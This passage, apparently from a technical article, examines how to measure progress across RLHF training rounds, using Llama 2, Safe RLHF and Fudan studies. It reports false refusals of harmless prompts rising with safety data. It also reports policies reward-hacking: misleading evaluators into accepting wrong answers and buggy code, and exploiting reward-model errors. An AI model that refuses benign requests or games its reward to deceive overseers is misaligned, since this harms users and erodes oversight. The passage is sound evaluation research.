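A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that two snapshots are equally good. *Collective Constitutional AI* collected 500 comparisons for each pair of three models and describes a 22-point Elo difference as only just significant. Detecting a difference that small with 80% power takes about 2,000 direct comparisons. It is safer to calculate the sample size from the smallest improvement that would change the decision than from the win rate in a pilot. Lee recommends the pilot method,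 with 30 to 100 judgements, but a pilot of 50 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so a result of 56% is consistent with anything from a clear loss to a large win.

### What raters miss

More comparisons reduce the effect of random mistakes. If people choose at random a fifth of the time, a true win rate of 60% appears as 58%, and the required sample rises from about 200 comparisons to 310.

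Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 91% of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. This doesn't prove that their original choices were wrong, because the swap came afterwards, but it suggests that many weren't firmly held. The participants also agreed with the published labels in Anthropic's dataset only 56.1% of the time. They were reading other people's conversations, which may be harder than judging replies to one's own questions.

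Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct mistakes that raters share. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. If a policy learns to sound right instead of being right, its reward score and its human Elo can rise together, and comparing the two wouldn't reveal the problem.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and evaluators with access to the passage had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, programmers had ten minutes to test a piece of code.

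After the question-answering model was trained against a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, evaluators approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but its accuracy barely changed. They accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers, up from 46.7% before training. For code, they accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. The code model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, and after training its faulty programs often passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on those from before training, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

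A later check of the code casts doubt on how far the question-answering result applies to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that training had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from them. The reward model didn't see the passages. The policy could therefore rarely learn to answer correctly, and its main way to raise its score was to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, used a newer model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased.

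The forum version of the critique *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that cutting long inputs is common in practice and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check it. That may justify withholding it from the reward model, but it doesn't explain why the policy should lack the passage it has to answer questions about.

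Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or retrain the coding model, where they found less severe cuts. The evidence that evaluators accepted more wrong answers still stands, but it comes from a policy that had little chance to learn the right ones. It supports a warning that human approval can miss wrong answers, but not an estimate of how often normal training misleads people.

Wen and colleagues also had people judge one answer at a time, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers chose between two. Seeing a competing reply may expose some errors, but it won't help if both snapshots make the same mistake or the wrong reply is more persuasive. A developer can check whether raters are missing errors by including questions with known answers among the prompts. If later snapshots win more of those comparisons without getting more answers right, the raters are rewarding something other than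 accuracy.

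## Comparing successive rounds with a changing reward model: Llama 2

When a project retrains its reward model each round, scores from different rounds aren't directly comparable, because the reward models can differ in zero point and scale. If the first policy averages 1.0 on the first reward model and the second policy averages 0.5 on the second, the second policy isn't necessarily worse.

Meta faced this problem with Llama 2-Chat, which went through five versions trained with human feedback, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5.

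### Rescoring every policy with one reward model

The solution is to have one reward model score every policy's responses to the same prompts. The scores in this table are invented. Bold marks the reward model each policy trained against.

| | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 | Reward model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | **1.0** | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Policy 2 | 1.9 | **0.5** | 1.0 |
| Policy 3 | 2.9 | 1.5 | **1.2** |
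| Fixed opponent | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Each reward model's column shows two improvements in a row, but a developer who had recorded only the bold scores would see a drop and then a rise. On reward model 3, the gains are 0.7 and 0.2, which convert to predicted preference rates of 67% and 55% over the previous policy.

The columns give different estimates of how much policy 3 improved. The newest reward model usually gives the better estimate, because its training data includes responses from more recent policies. But policy 3 was trained against reward model 3, so even a gain of 0.2 may be too high. One round later, the developer can get a better estimate from reward model 4, after training it on comparisons that include policy 3's responses and before training any policy against it. Reward model 4 will still share with the earlier ones any errors that come from the labelers or the base model.

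Rescoring takes little compute if the developer saves each policy's responses. Llama 2's progress curve used 2,170 prompts, so five versions produce 10,850 responses, which any later reward model can score without running the old policies again.

The prompts have to stay the same too. Meta asked its annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to more complex ones. When Touvron and colleagues used one reward model to score responses to prompts from successive batches, both the median and the highest scores fell. They concluded that the later prompts were harder, but scores for different prompts aren't on the same scale, so other differences could have contributed. A policy tested each week on that week's prompts could therefore appear not to improve even when it had. A fixed set of prompts also becomes less representative over time, and Nie and colleagues periodically updated theirs.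 After an update, the developer needs the old policies' weights to generate their responses to the new prompts.

A developer also needs to know how each recorded score was calculated. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends documenting thresholds and normalisation and versioning them together with the reward model. Llama 2's reinforcement learning, for example, used the safety score as the reward if the prompt carried a safety tag or the response scored below 0.15 for safety, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Meta then "whitened" the result, which usually means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If a developer does this separately for each batch, the average is always zero, however good the responses are, so the developer needs the scores from before this step to track progress.

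Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, also rescale scores to a mean of zero and a variance of one, but they do it to compare two reward models. The rescaling removes differences in zero point and spread between the models. A developer comparing rounds should calculate the mean and variance once, on a common set of responses, and apply them to every policy's scores.

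### What a fixed opponent adds

Scoring another model's responses to the same prompts gives the curve a reference point. On reward model 3, the first invented policy scores 0.6 below the other model, the second 0.1 above it, and the third 0.3 above it. These differences convert to predicted preferences of 35%, 52% and 57% for the policies, so the second is about level with the other model and the third is slightly ahead.

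Rescoring is still necessary when the policies are compared with the opponent. If we score each policy and the opponent with that policy's own reward model, the differences are −0.5, 0.3 and 0.3. They no longer show the false setback, but they also don't show the improvement from policy 2 to policy 3.

Small gains are also easier to see when successive versions are compared with the same opponent. In human comparisons, the win rate of Nie and colleagues' character models against GPT-4o rose from 37.4% at version 3 to 46.2% at version 7, although no version won more than 52.5% against the one before it.

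Comparing the policy with a fixed opponent can't correct for overoptimisation. Only the policy is trained to raise the reward score, so if it learns to exploit the reward model's errors, its apparent lead over the opponent grows.

The opponent's settings also have to stay fixed. In Meta's human evaluation, Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT on 36% of prompts when both models received the same system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. When Touvron and colleagues removed ChatGPT's system prompt but left Llama 2-Chat unchanged, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose to 44% overall and to nearly 49% on single-turn prompts.

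### From RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5

Meta collected its comparisons in 14 weekly batches that grew from 5,561 pairs to 249,356. As the data accumulated, it trained better reward models and used them to train each new version of the policy.

Up to RLHF-V4, the researchers trained the policy only by rejection sampling. They sampled several responses to each prompt from the most recent 70-billion-parameter policy, scored them with the best reward model available, and fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring ones. They trained smaller versions of Llama 2-Chat on responses from the largest one. After V4, they added PPO, which adjusts the policy repeatedly and scores new responses after each adjustment. They ran it for 200 to 400 iterations of 512 responses each. Each iteration took about 330 seconds for the largest model, so its run took between 18 and 37 hours.

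Each round produced several variants of the policy. To choose between them, Touvron and colleagues first looked at how much the scores from the latest reward models had improved, which saved money and time. Scores within a round are on the same scale because the same reward models scored every variant, but the comparison still favours whichever variant has best learned to exploit those models. With rejection sampling, the same reward model error can also affect the result twice, because the scores determine which responses the policy learns from and then help determine which policy is chosen.

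People checked major versions later, but the paper's human preference results are for the finished models, so they can't confirm how much each round gained over the last.

### The curve against ChatGPT

Touvron and colleagues tracked progress by plotting Llama 2-Chat's win rate against ChatGPT, from the supervised versions through the RLHF versions. One axis shows safety, measured on 1,586 prompts, and the other shows helpfulness, measured on 584. According to Meta's own safety and helpfulness reward models, the win rate was above 50% on both axes after RLHF-V3.

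The curve follows two of the rules for comparing rounds by using a validation set of prompts and a single opponent. Touvron and colleagues don't state whether the same pair of reward models judged every version. If later reward models judged later versions, the change of judge could account for part of each step in the curve.

The number of prompts also limits the curve's precision. Near 50%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points for helpfulness and 2.5 for safety. Reusing the prompts makes comparisons between versions somewhat more precise, but a change of one or two points in helpfulness could still be due to chance.

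Touvron and colleagues warned that their reward models may favour Llama 2-Chat, so they also plotted the progression with GPT-4, which had no part in Meta's training, as the judge. They randomly swapped the order of the two responses so that position wouldn't favour either model. Llama 2-Chat's win rates were lower with GPT-4 as the judge than with Meta's reward models, but the latest version still had a win rate of more than 60%.

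### Reward models, GPT-4 and people

The human evaluation of helpfulness used 1,917 single-turn and 2,256 multi-turn prompts. Three annotators compared each pair of responses on a seven-point scale, with "about the same" in the middle. The largest Llama 2-Chat won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, so it lost 32.5%.

| Judge | Prompts | Treatment of ties | Result for Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
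| Meta's reward models | 1,586 safety, 584 helpfulness | Not stated | Above 50% on both axes after V3 |
| GPT-4 | Same prompts | Probably excluded | More than 60% for the latest version |
| People | About 4,000 helpfulness prompts | Reported separately | 36% wins, 31.5% ties, 32.5% losses |

A reader who sets 36% beside 60% would think that people strongly disagreed with GPT-4. But 36% counts every tie as a failure to win. If each tie counts as half a win, the human result is 51.75%. Excluding ties, as Touvron and colleagues did in another chart of GPT-4's judgements, gives

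$$\frac{36}{36+32.5} = 52.6\%$$

so the gap to GPT-4 is more than 7 points instead of more than 24.

Even the finding that Llama 2-Chat won more often than it lost is fairly uncertain. Its lead is 3.5 points, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points if each prompt provides one verdict, and that margin does not allow for the choice of prompts or raters. Touvron and colleagues describe the model as competitive with ChatGPT, which fits these figures.

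Ties can also separate a reward model from people when neither has made a clear mistake. A reward model gives almost every pair different scores, so it picks a winner even when people see no difference. Suppose it agrees with people on every win and loss, but favours Llama 2-Chat on two thirds of the ties because it slightly prefers that model's style. It would report a win rate of

$$36 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 31.5 = 57\%$$

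compared with 51.75% for people with ties split. A developer can check for this by calculating the reward model's win rate separately on the pairs that people judged to be ties.

The criteria also differed. Meta's reward models scored safety and helpfulness separately, whereas the human raters chose the response that was more helpful "while also being safe and honest". A response with a long warning might therefore win on safety but lose in the human evaluation. The prompts in the human evaluation covered factual questions, writing, language help, recommendations and dialogue, but not coding or reasoning. If Llama 2-Chat was relatively better or worse at the kinds of prompts in the validation set, the win rates would differ even with a perfect reward model. Touvron and colleagues also don't say whether ChatGPT had a system prompt when they made the progress curve. In the human evaluation,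 the system prompt made an 8-point difference.

Random errors may explain part of the gap between the win rates that GPT-4 and Meta's reward models gave Llama 2-Chat. GPT-4 agreed with Meta's labelers less often than the helpfulness reward model did, and random errors pull a win rate towards 50%. GPT-4 could therefore have given Llama 2-Chat a lower win rate even if the reward models weren't biased in its favour.

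Random errors can't explain why GPT-4's figure was higher than the one from human judges. GPT-4 agreed with 58.6% of Meta's helpfulness labels. If human judges had also given Llama 2-Chat a 52.6% win rate on the validation prompts, and GPT-4 had made independent errors on the other 41.4% of comparisons, its figure would have been about 50.4%. Either Llama 2-Chat did better on the validation prompts than on the prompts people judged, or GPT-4's judgments favored something about its responses that mattered less to people. Having people judge a few hundred of the validation pairs would help distinguish these explanations.

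The human evaluation is also an imperfect standard. Agreement between raters on helpfulness, measured by AC2, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, and the comparison with ChatGPT scored towards the bottom of that range. An earlier trial with five annotators per comparison instead of three made little difference, so adding a few more annotators wouldn't have helped much. Raters also sometimes preferred Llama 2-Chat's style when both models had answered a factual question correctly, so its lead on factual questions doesn't show that it made fewer factual errors.

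Meta's annotators created the multi-turn prompts in four ways: by talking to ChatGPT, by talking to Llama 2-Chat, by alternating between them, or by continuing with the better of the two models' replies. This variety matters because, as Anthropic's experiment showed, a policy's apparent gain can depend heavily on the conversations used to measure it. But raters judged only the last response, so the evaluation couldn't measure which model was better to work with over a whole conversation.

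For safety, Meta instead had three raters score each response to about 2,000 adversarial prompts from 1 to 5, and a majority decided whether it violated the safety guidelines. Llama 2-Chat's violation rate was similar to or lower than those of the other models. Raters agreed much more than they did on helpfulness, with an average AC2 of 0.92 for Llama 2-Chat's responses. However, the violation rate can't be compared with the win rate on the curve's safety axis, because two models that both avoid violations on a prompt have equal violation rates there, but one still wins under the reward model.

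### What the average hid

Touvron and colleagues read RLHF-V3's outputs and found that it was worse than earlier versions at writing poems that rhyme. They describe the versions as improving continuously up to then, and Llama 2-Chat passed ChatGPT on their curve after V3.

An average can easily rise while one skill declines. Suppose 2% of the helpfulness prompts, or about 12 of the 584, ask for rhyming verse. If the score falls by 2.0 on those prompts and rises by 0.3 on all the others, the average still rises by

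$$0.98\times 0.3 - 0.02\times 2.0 = 0.25$$

Breaking the score down by type of prompt would help only if there were enough prompts of each type, and 12 are too few to measure a small change. To track a particular skill, a developer needs a separate set of prompts for it to reuse in every round. The reward model also has to distinguish good rhymes from bad ones, or its score for these prompts won't fall when the rhymes get worse.

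The researchers traced the problem to training V3 only on responses sampled from V2. Because each version started again from the base model, V3 could learn from the earlier rounds only through V2's responses. If V2 rarely produced a good rhyme, even its best responses would be poor examples. From the next version on, the researchers included the highest-scoring responses from all earlier rounds. They report that this fixed the problem and brought considerable improvements, but they don't give figures.

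Meta found a similar blind spot when it measured the effect of safety training. Touvron and colleagues trained six variants of the model, each with about 900,000 helpfulness examples, and increased the number of safety examples from zero to about 100,000. The average safety score rose sharply while the average helpfulness score stayed flat, so the extra safety data had no downside by those two measures.

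But while talking to the models, the researchers noticed that those with more safety training were more cautious. They then built a classifier to detect false refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests because of misplaced safety concerns. False refusals became more common as the amount of safety data increased. On ordinary helpfulness prompts, the rate reached only about 0.05%, so even if every false refusal had lowered a response's score from 1 to 0, the average score would have fallen by 0.0005. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that the researchers wrote to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack".

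The average helpfulness score was accurate for ordinary prompts, where false refusals were rare, but it was a poor guide to how the model handled requests that happened to contain alarming words. Small sets of difficult prompts can reveal such problems, but someone first has to notice what to test for. In both of these cases, people noticed by using the model or reading its outputs.

### Checks outside the curve

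Touvron and colleagues also scored their models with a more general reward model, trained on a variety of public comparison datasets, to guard against reward diverging from human preference. They had not observed any divergence by the time they published.

Llama 2 doesn't report the general reward model's scores, its accuracy, its training datasets or how large a gap would have counted as divergence. The accuracy matters because a weak reward model might miss a real decline. Both public reward models that Meta tested on its helpfulness pairs did little better than chance. Meta's general model may have been much better, but without a figure, readers can't tell how much weight to give its agreement with the main reward models. It also wasn't fully independent of them, because they were trained partly on public comparisons too, and all of the models could have learned the same errors from that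 data.

As a last safeguard, Meta had people compare the new policy with the previous one. It sampled responses from both when it collected the next batch of comparisons. Annotators would have chosen between old and new responses anyway, so the check added almost no work. It is useful because the judgements come from people, the prompts are new, and the same annotators judge both policies under the same instructions.

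The batches were large enough to measure the new policy's win rate against the old one very precisely. The tenth contained 136,729 comparisons. If only 5% of them had paired the two policies, those comparisons (about 6,800) would have given an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 51.7% from 50%, assuming that they were independent. Touvron and colleagues don't publish any of these win rates, although they would have been the most direct evidence of progress between rounds.

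A developer who copies the method should control the sampling settings. Meta also varied the temperature, which sets how random a model's responses are, to make its training data more diverse. If the old policy runs at a higher temperature than the new one, the new policy may win because of that difference. Comparing only pairs sampled at the same temperature avoids this problem.

As the policies improved, the share of response pairs that annotators rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose dramatically. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of choosing between two equally good responses. The responses may also have become more alike, since the paper reports that RLHF made the model's answers to factual prompts less varied. The increase is therefore consistent with progress but doesn't establish it.

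For safety, Meta also had a measure of progress that didn't depend on a reward model. Its red teams, which included more than 350 people over the project, tried to provoke harmful responses, and the researchers counted how many successful prompts each person found per hour. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figure fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining. The measure has a natural zero and the same unit in every round, but it depends on the testers, who may become more skilled with practice or run out of ideas.

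The researchers also retested each new candidate on the prompts that had elicited unsafe responses in the previous exercise. On average, candidates resisted 90% of them. That figure is less reliable as evidence of general safety because the researchers trained models on data from the exercises, so a model could learn to resist those particular prompts and remain vulnerable to new ones.

### Does retraining prevent overoptimisation?

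Touvron and colleagues suggest that updating their models in rounds may have helped prevent divergence. This is plausible because if a policy starts producing a kind of bad response that the reward model overrates, annotators will see examples in the next batch and reject them, and the next reward model can learn from their choices.

Wolf and colleagues tested this in a simulation, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labelers. In each round, the large model labeled responses to 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained a small reward model on those labels, then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against the small model. They ran four rounds, usually with eight random seeds, and measured the policy on 2,000 new prompts.

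In the first round, the small reward model's score kept rising while the true score, given by the large reward model, collapsed, falling below zero beyond a KL distance of about 200. In later rounds, the gap between the two scores narrowed and the true score stayed positive even at large KL distances. The gains shrank with each round and levelled off after about three. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds.

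This supports Meta's idea, but only when the rounds are run in certain ways. The best results came from training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restarting each policy from the original supervised model. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, the policy couldn't recover from overoptimisation, and its average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Llama 2's process was close to the most successful one, since Meta kept its old comparisons and restarted each policy from the base model.

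Pooling the comparisons makes the data both newer and larger, so the size of the dataset could explain some of the improvement. But fresh responses helped even when the amount of data stayed the same. Reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons did much better in the fourth round than in the first, although not as well as those trained on all 4,000.

Wolf and colleagues compared not only the average scores from the small and large reward models but also the full distributions, using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero when two distributions match. In every round, the discrepancy rose again once the policy had moved far from its starting point, even where the averages were close. The statistic doesn't measure whether the two reward models give high scores to the *same* responses, so a low value doesn't prove that they agree. Comparing scores response by response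 would be a stricter test.

The simulation can't show what happened with Llama 2. The simulation's first reward model was trained on only 1,000 comparisons, so it had far more room for improvement than a project with over a million would have. The simulation also leaves out mistakes that human labelers share, which each new round of comparisons would pass on to the next reward model.

A simpler possible explanation for the lack of divergence is that Meta may not have optimised very hard before it introduced PPO. How hard it optimised depends on the number of responses it sampled per prompt. With an unchanged reward model and perfect imitation of the chosen responses, four rounds of picking the best of 4 would amount to picking the best of 256, and four rounds of picking the best of 100 would amount to picking the best of 100 million. Touvron and colleagues plot results for up to 100 samples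 but don't state the number they used for training, so a reader can't tell whether retraining the reward model prevented divergence or the optimisation was too weak to cause it.

Retraining could even make matters worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, start from the fact that a policy's responses have two effects. They earn a reward now, and they become training data that changes the next reward model. A policy that took both effects into account would maximise

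$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \langle \bar g, I(x,y)\rangle$$

where $r$ is the current reward score. $I(x,y)$ is the change in the reward model's parameters when the response carries slightly more weight in its training data, and $\bar g$ is the direction of change that raises the policy's average reward fastest. The second term is negative for a response whose label would lead the next reward model to give lower rewards. Standard training leaves this term out, so the policy moves towards whatever the current reward model overrates. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the resulting data can then reinforce the reward model's errors.

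Accurate labels should normally correct those errors instead, as they did for Wolf and colleagues. In small experiments, Gauthier and colleagues found that the harmful loop was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. A narrow range of responses could cause a similar problem. If every response from the latest policy is long, for example, comparisons between them give the reward model little evidence that a short answer would have been better. Keeping older comparisons in the training data, as Meta did, reduces that risk. Gauthier and colleagues' proof assumes that the reward model's training loss has a single minimum, which isn't generally true of large neural networks. The proof therefore identifies a way retraining can fail but doesn't show how often it does.

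The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise concludes that updating the reward model along with the policy reduces the mismatch between them but isn't enough on its own, because the two can converge on a new, less obvious form of exploitation. The reward curve would then look normal in every round, and rescoring the old policies with the newest reward model wouldn't reveal the problem.

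A direct test of Meta's idea would need two series of policies. For the first, the developer would repeatedly retrain the reward model on comparisons of responses from the latest policy. For the second, it would retrain the reward model on the same number of additional comparisons, but all between responses from the initial model. People would then judge both series at several points to see whether the gap between predicted and actual preference grows more slowly in the first. Anthropic's controlled experiment with newer comparisons came close to this design, but it tested which policy people preferred, not how far each reward model's predictions had diverged from their choices.

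## Using another developer's model as the judge

Reading outputs and collecting human comparisons both take time, so many developers add a faster check between the reward model's score and the human comparisons. They give another developer's chat model a prompt with two responses and ask it which is better. Touvron and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge for Llama 2. Like a held-out reward model, the judge is not used in training but may share the training reward model's errors.

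### Running the comparison

The developer sets aside a fixed list of prompts, then generates responses from each snapshot of the policy and from one opponent, usually the policy's starting model, for the judge to compare. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practical handbook, recommends at least 500 varied prompts and counts a win rate above 55% as a meaningful improvement. But with 500 prompts and no ties, a test has only about a 61% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from 50%. The handbook also treats a rising reward score with a flat win rate as a sign of reward hacking (exploiting the reward model's errors), but with 500 prompts, a flat win rate may only mean that the test missed a small gain.

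Judges can favour a response because of its position in the prompt. If a judge picks the first of two equally good responses 60% of the time, a developer who always puts the new policy's response first will measure a 60% win rate even when the new policy is no better than the old one. Randomising the order removes this bias on average. Showing the judge every pair in both orders also reveals which verdicts depend on the order, and the developer can count those as ties.

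The developer should decide how to count ties before looking at the results, because judges differ in how often they declare one. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and human evaluators compare a policy with its starting model on 100 helpfulness prompts. After the first round of training, GPT-4 gave the policy 39 wins, 52 ties and 9 losses. The human evaluators gave it 44 wins, 39 ties and 17 losses.

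| Treatment of ties | Win rate by GPT-4 | Win rate by people |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures to win | 39% | 44% |
| Count as half a win | 65% | 63.5% |
| Excluded | 81% | 72% |

GPT-4 gives a lower win rate than human judges do when only wins count, a much higher one when ties are excluded, and nearly the same one when ties count as half a win.

Judges may reward length for its own sake, so AlpacaEval 2.0 reports both a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which estimates what the result would be if both responses were equally long. In *RRM* (2024), an ordinary reward model and one designed to resist reward hacking each picked the best of eight responses from the same chat model. The raw win rates of their choices against GPT-4 were close, at 45.8% and 47.2%. The length-controlled rates were 44.2% and 54.4%, because the second reward model's choices were 23% shorter on average.

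Correcting for length can also make a training gain look larger. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small Qwen model whose responses became 44% shorter after training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Its raw win rate rose 2.8 points, from 69.4% to 72.2%, while its length-controlled win rate rose 17.7 points, from 59.4% to 77.1%. A developer should report both rates and the average response length, since some longer answers are better because they contain more information.

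### Measuring the judge against people

People should label a sample of the same pairs so that the developer knows how far to trust the judge on the rest. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) gives a good example of this for scores of single responses. Its three authors rated 150 responses for harm from 1 to 5, without seeing the model, the training step or the judge's score. They compared the judge with the average of two raters, then compared the remaining rater with the same average.

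The judge ordered the responses about as well as a person did, with a rank correlation of 0.83 against 0.82. It did slightly worse on a statistic that also counts differences in level (0.79 against 0.81), which fits its tendency to rate some groups of responses as less harmful than people did. The paper therefore uses the judge to track changes during training, not to measure absolute levels. This works only if the judge's leniency stays constant as the policy changes. The researchers chose responses with a wide range of judge scores, which tends to produce higher correlations than a developer would find among similar responses from neighbouring snapshots.

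For pairwise verdicts, a single agreement figure can conceal a bias towards the new policy. The human sample should supply two rates. One, $h$, is how often the judge picks the new policy when people prefer it, and the other, $f$, is how often the judge picks it when people prefer the old one. If the judge's win rate over all the prompts is $w$, the human win rate without ties is about

$$p = \frac{w-f}{h-f}$$

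If $h$ is 90%, $f$ is 25% and the judge's win rate is 62%, the formula gives a human win rate of 57%. The judge's win rate is 5 points too high even though its choices match people's on about 84% of these pairs. Both $h$ and $f$ have to be measured on outputs from the policies under test, because they can change as the policy's style changes.

### Same direction, different size

Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model over three rounds in *Safe RLHF* (2023), using separate models to score helpfulness and harm. GPT-4 and human evaluators each compared the starting model and the policies from each round, and the researchers fitted Elo scores to each set of verdicts. The table shows the total Elo gain over the three rounds and the win rate over the starting model that this gain implies.

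| Quality | Gain by GPT-4 | Gain by people |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 245 Elo (80%) | 364 Elo (89%) |
| Harmlessness | 268 Elo (82%) | 238 Elo (80%) |

The GPT-4 and human evaluations, which Dai and colleagues call almost consistent, agree on the direction of change, but the helpfulness gain is 119 Elo points smaller under GPT-4. The Elo scale exaggerates this gap because it stretches large leads, and the difference in win rate is only 9 points. Random errors, which pull a win rate towards 50%, could account for all of it. If GPT-4 agreed with people on 89% of pairs, a human win rate of 89% would appear as 80%. A judge can therefore match people on most pairs and rank every policy correctly while showing a much smaller gain.

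Random errors can't explain the harmlessness result, because they would have shrunk the human gain of 238 points to about 174 at the same 89% agreement, and GPT-4's gain was larger than the human one. The judging instructions may be the cause. Under them, a response that was already safe should also try to offer more helpful information, so a policy could win harmlessness comparisons by being more helpful. The crowdworkers who labelled the training data ranked helpfulness and harmlessness independently. If the human evaluators did the same, they wouldn't have given credit for extra helpfulness in the harmlessness comparisons.

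The treatment of ties is another possible explanation. In the first-round results from Wang and colleagues, GPT-4's estimate is 90 Elo points above the human one when ties are excluded, but the two are almost equal when a tie counts as half a win. Dai and colleagues don't say how they counted ties or whether they varied the order of the responses, although they instructed GPT-4 to avoid position bias.

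Their crowdworkers also labelled each response as safe or harmful. The share labelled harmful fell from 53.1% for the starting model to 2.5% after the third round. This measure is easier to interpret than either harmlessness gain because it doesn't depend on a comparison model or a rule for counting ties.

Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 91% of the time and that the annotators agreed with one another 93% of the time, so they relied mainly on GPT-4 for their later experiments. But agreement was lower in the first helpfulness round, at most 87%, assuming GPT-4 and the annotators judged the same responses. Their counts of wins, ties and losses differ so much that they must have given different verdicts on at least 13 of the 100 prompts.

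The annotators also agreed with each other far more often than InstructGPT's training labelers did (73%), probably because a trained policy and its starting model often write responses of clearly different quality. GPT-4 agreed far less often with Meta's labelers, whose comparisons included many close pairs. A judge that usually agrees with people when comparing a policy with its starting model may therefore agree much less often when comparing policies from two successive rounds, so its agreement has to be measured again for those comparisons.

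### When the reward rises and both judges disagree

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group at Fudan University, compared the reward curve with human and GPT-4 judgements. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with a standard version of PPO. The training loss converged and the reward score rose, but higher reward did not mean better behaviour according to either human or GPT-4 judgements. The researchers conclude that the reward score can't reliably predict a policy's performance during training.

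The policy had settled into fixed patterns that the reward model overrated. Its responses became uniformly longer and more predictable. Zheng and colleagues suggest watching response length, KL distance and perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to a language model. Developers can use these measures to detect a collapse quickly without a judge, but not to determine which of two stable policies is better.

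A reward score can track quality, so their conclusion is too broad if it rules this out. The collapse came from one way of running PPO, and Stiennon and colleagues had found that light optimisation improved summaries as predicted. When the Fudan group added a KL penalty and other constraints, people preferred the resulting policy to its starting model. It won 62% of human comparisons and lost 5% on English prompts designed to test harmlessness, and won 44% and lost 30% on helpfulness.

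GPT-4 also favoured the trained policy, with more ties on the harmful prompts. Zheng and colleagues describe a larger improvement in helpfulness under GPT-4 than under human evaluation, the reverse of the result in *Safe RLHF*, so a correction from one project shouldn't be applied to another.

Wang and colleagues later saw signs of a decline in the fourth round of training a dialogue model. Between rounds, they had retrained the reward model to spread the scores of the newest policy's responses further apart, without collecting new human labels. In the fourth round the reward kept rising, but the policy beat the starting model less often than the third-round policy had.

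| Test and judge | Round 3: win / tie / loss | Round 4: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, GPT-4 | 73 / 23 / 4 | 67 / 27 / 6 |
| Helpfulness, people | 69 / 29 / 2 | 65 / 23 / 12 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-4 | 69 / 28 / 3 | 64 / 31 / 5 |
| Harmlessness, people | 72 / 22 / 6 | 68 / 27 / 5 |

This is the pattern overoptimisation produces, but the evidence for it is weak. Each test used only 100 prompts, so a fall of 4 to 6 points in the share of wins could easily be due to chance. The table's four rows are also not fully independent, because GPT-4 and people judged the same two policies. Comparing the third-round and fourth-round policies directly, on several hundred prompts, would have been a much stronger test.

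### When the judge isn't independent

An external judge can confirm a false gain if it shares the reward model's tastes. Suppose people don't care about length, but the judge and the reward model both favour the longer of two responses. The policy learns to write the longer response on 80% of prompts, and the judge picks the longer one 65% of the time. The judge's win rate for the policy is then

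$$0.80 \times 0.65 + 0.20 \times 0.35 = 0.59$$

even though people would see no improvement. The reward model used by Zheng and colleagues had tastes that a judge could plausibly share. In the Chinese test pairs where it differed most from people, it gave higher scores to much longer answers, some of which invented facts. In English, it marked down honest admissions of ignorance.

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 usually agreed with reward models when they strongly favoured the response a crowdworker had rejected. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's public comparisons, then sorted a validation set by how strongly the ten favoured the crowdworker's choice. GPT-4 labelled the same pairs. It agreed with the crowdworkers on 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the reward models most strongly favoured the crowdworker's choice, 54.4% of pairs where the average score difference was near zero,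 and 16.4% of the 500 pairs where the reward models most strongly favoured the other response.

The researchers take this as evidence that many of those crowdworker labels were wrong. They may be right, since Anthropic's own researchers often disagreed with its crowdworkers. But the numbers would be the same if GPT-4 and the reward models both favored answers that the crowdworkers had good reason to reject, perhaps because those answers were fluent and detailed. People would have to check the disputed pairs carefully to tell these explanations apart.

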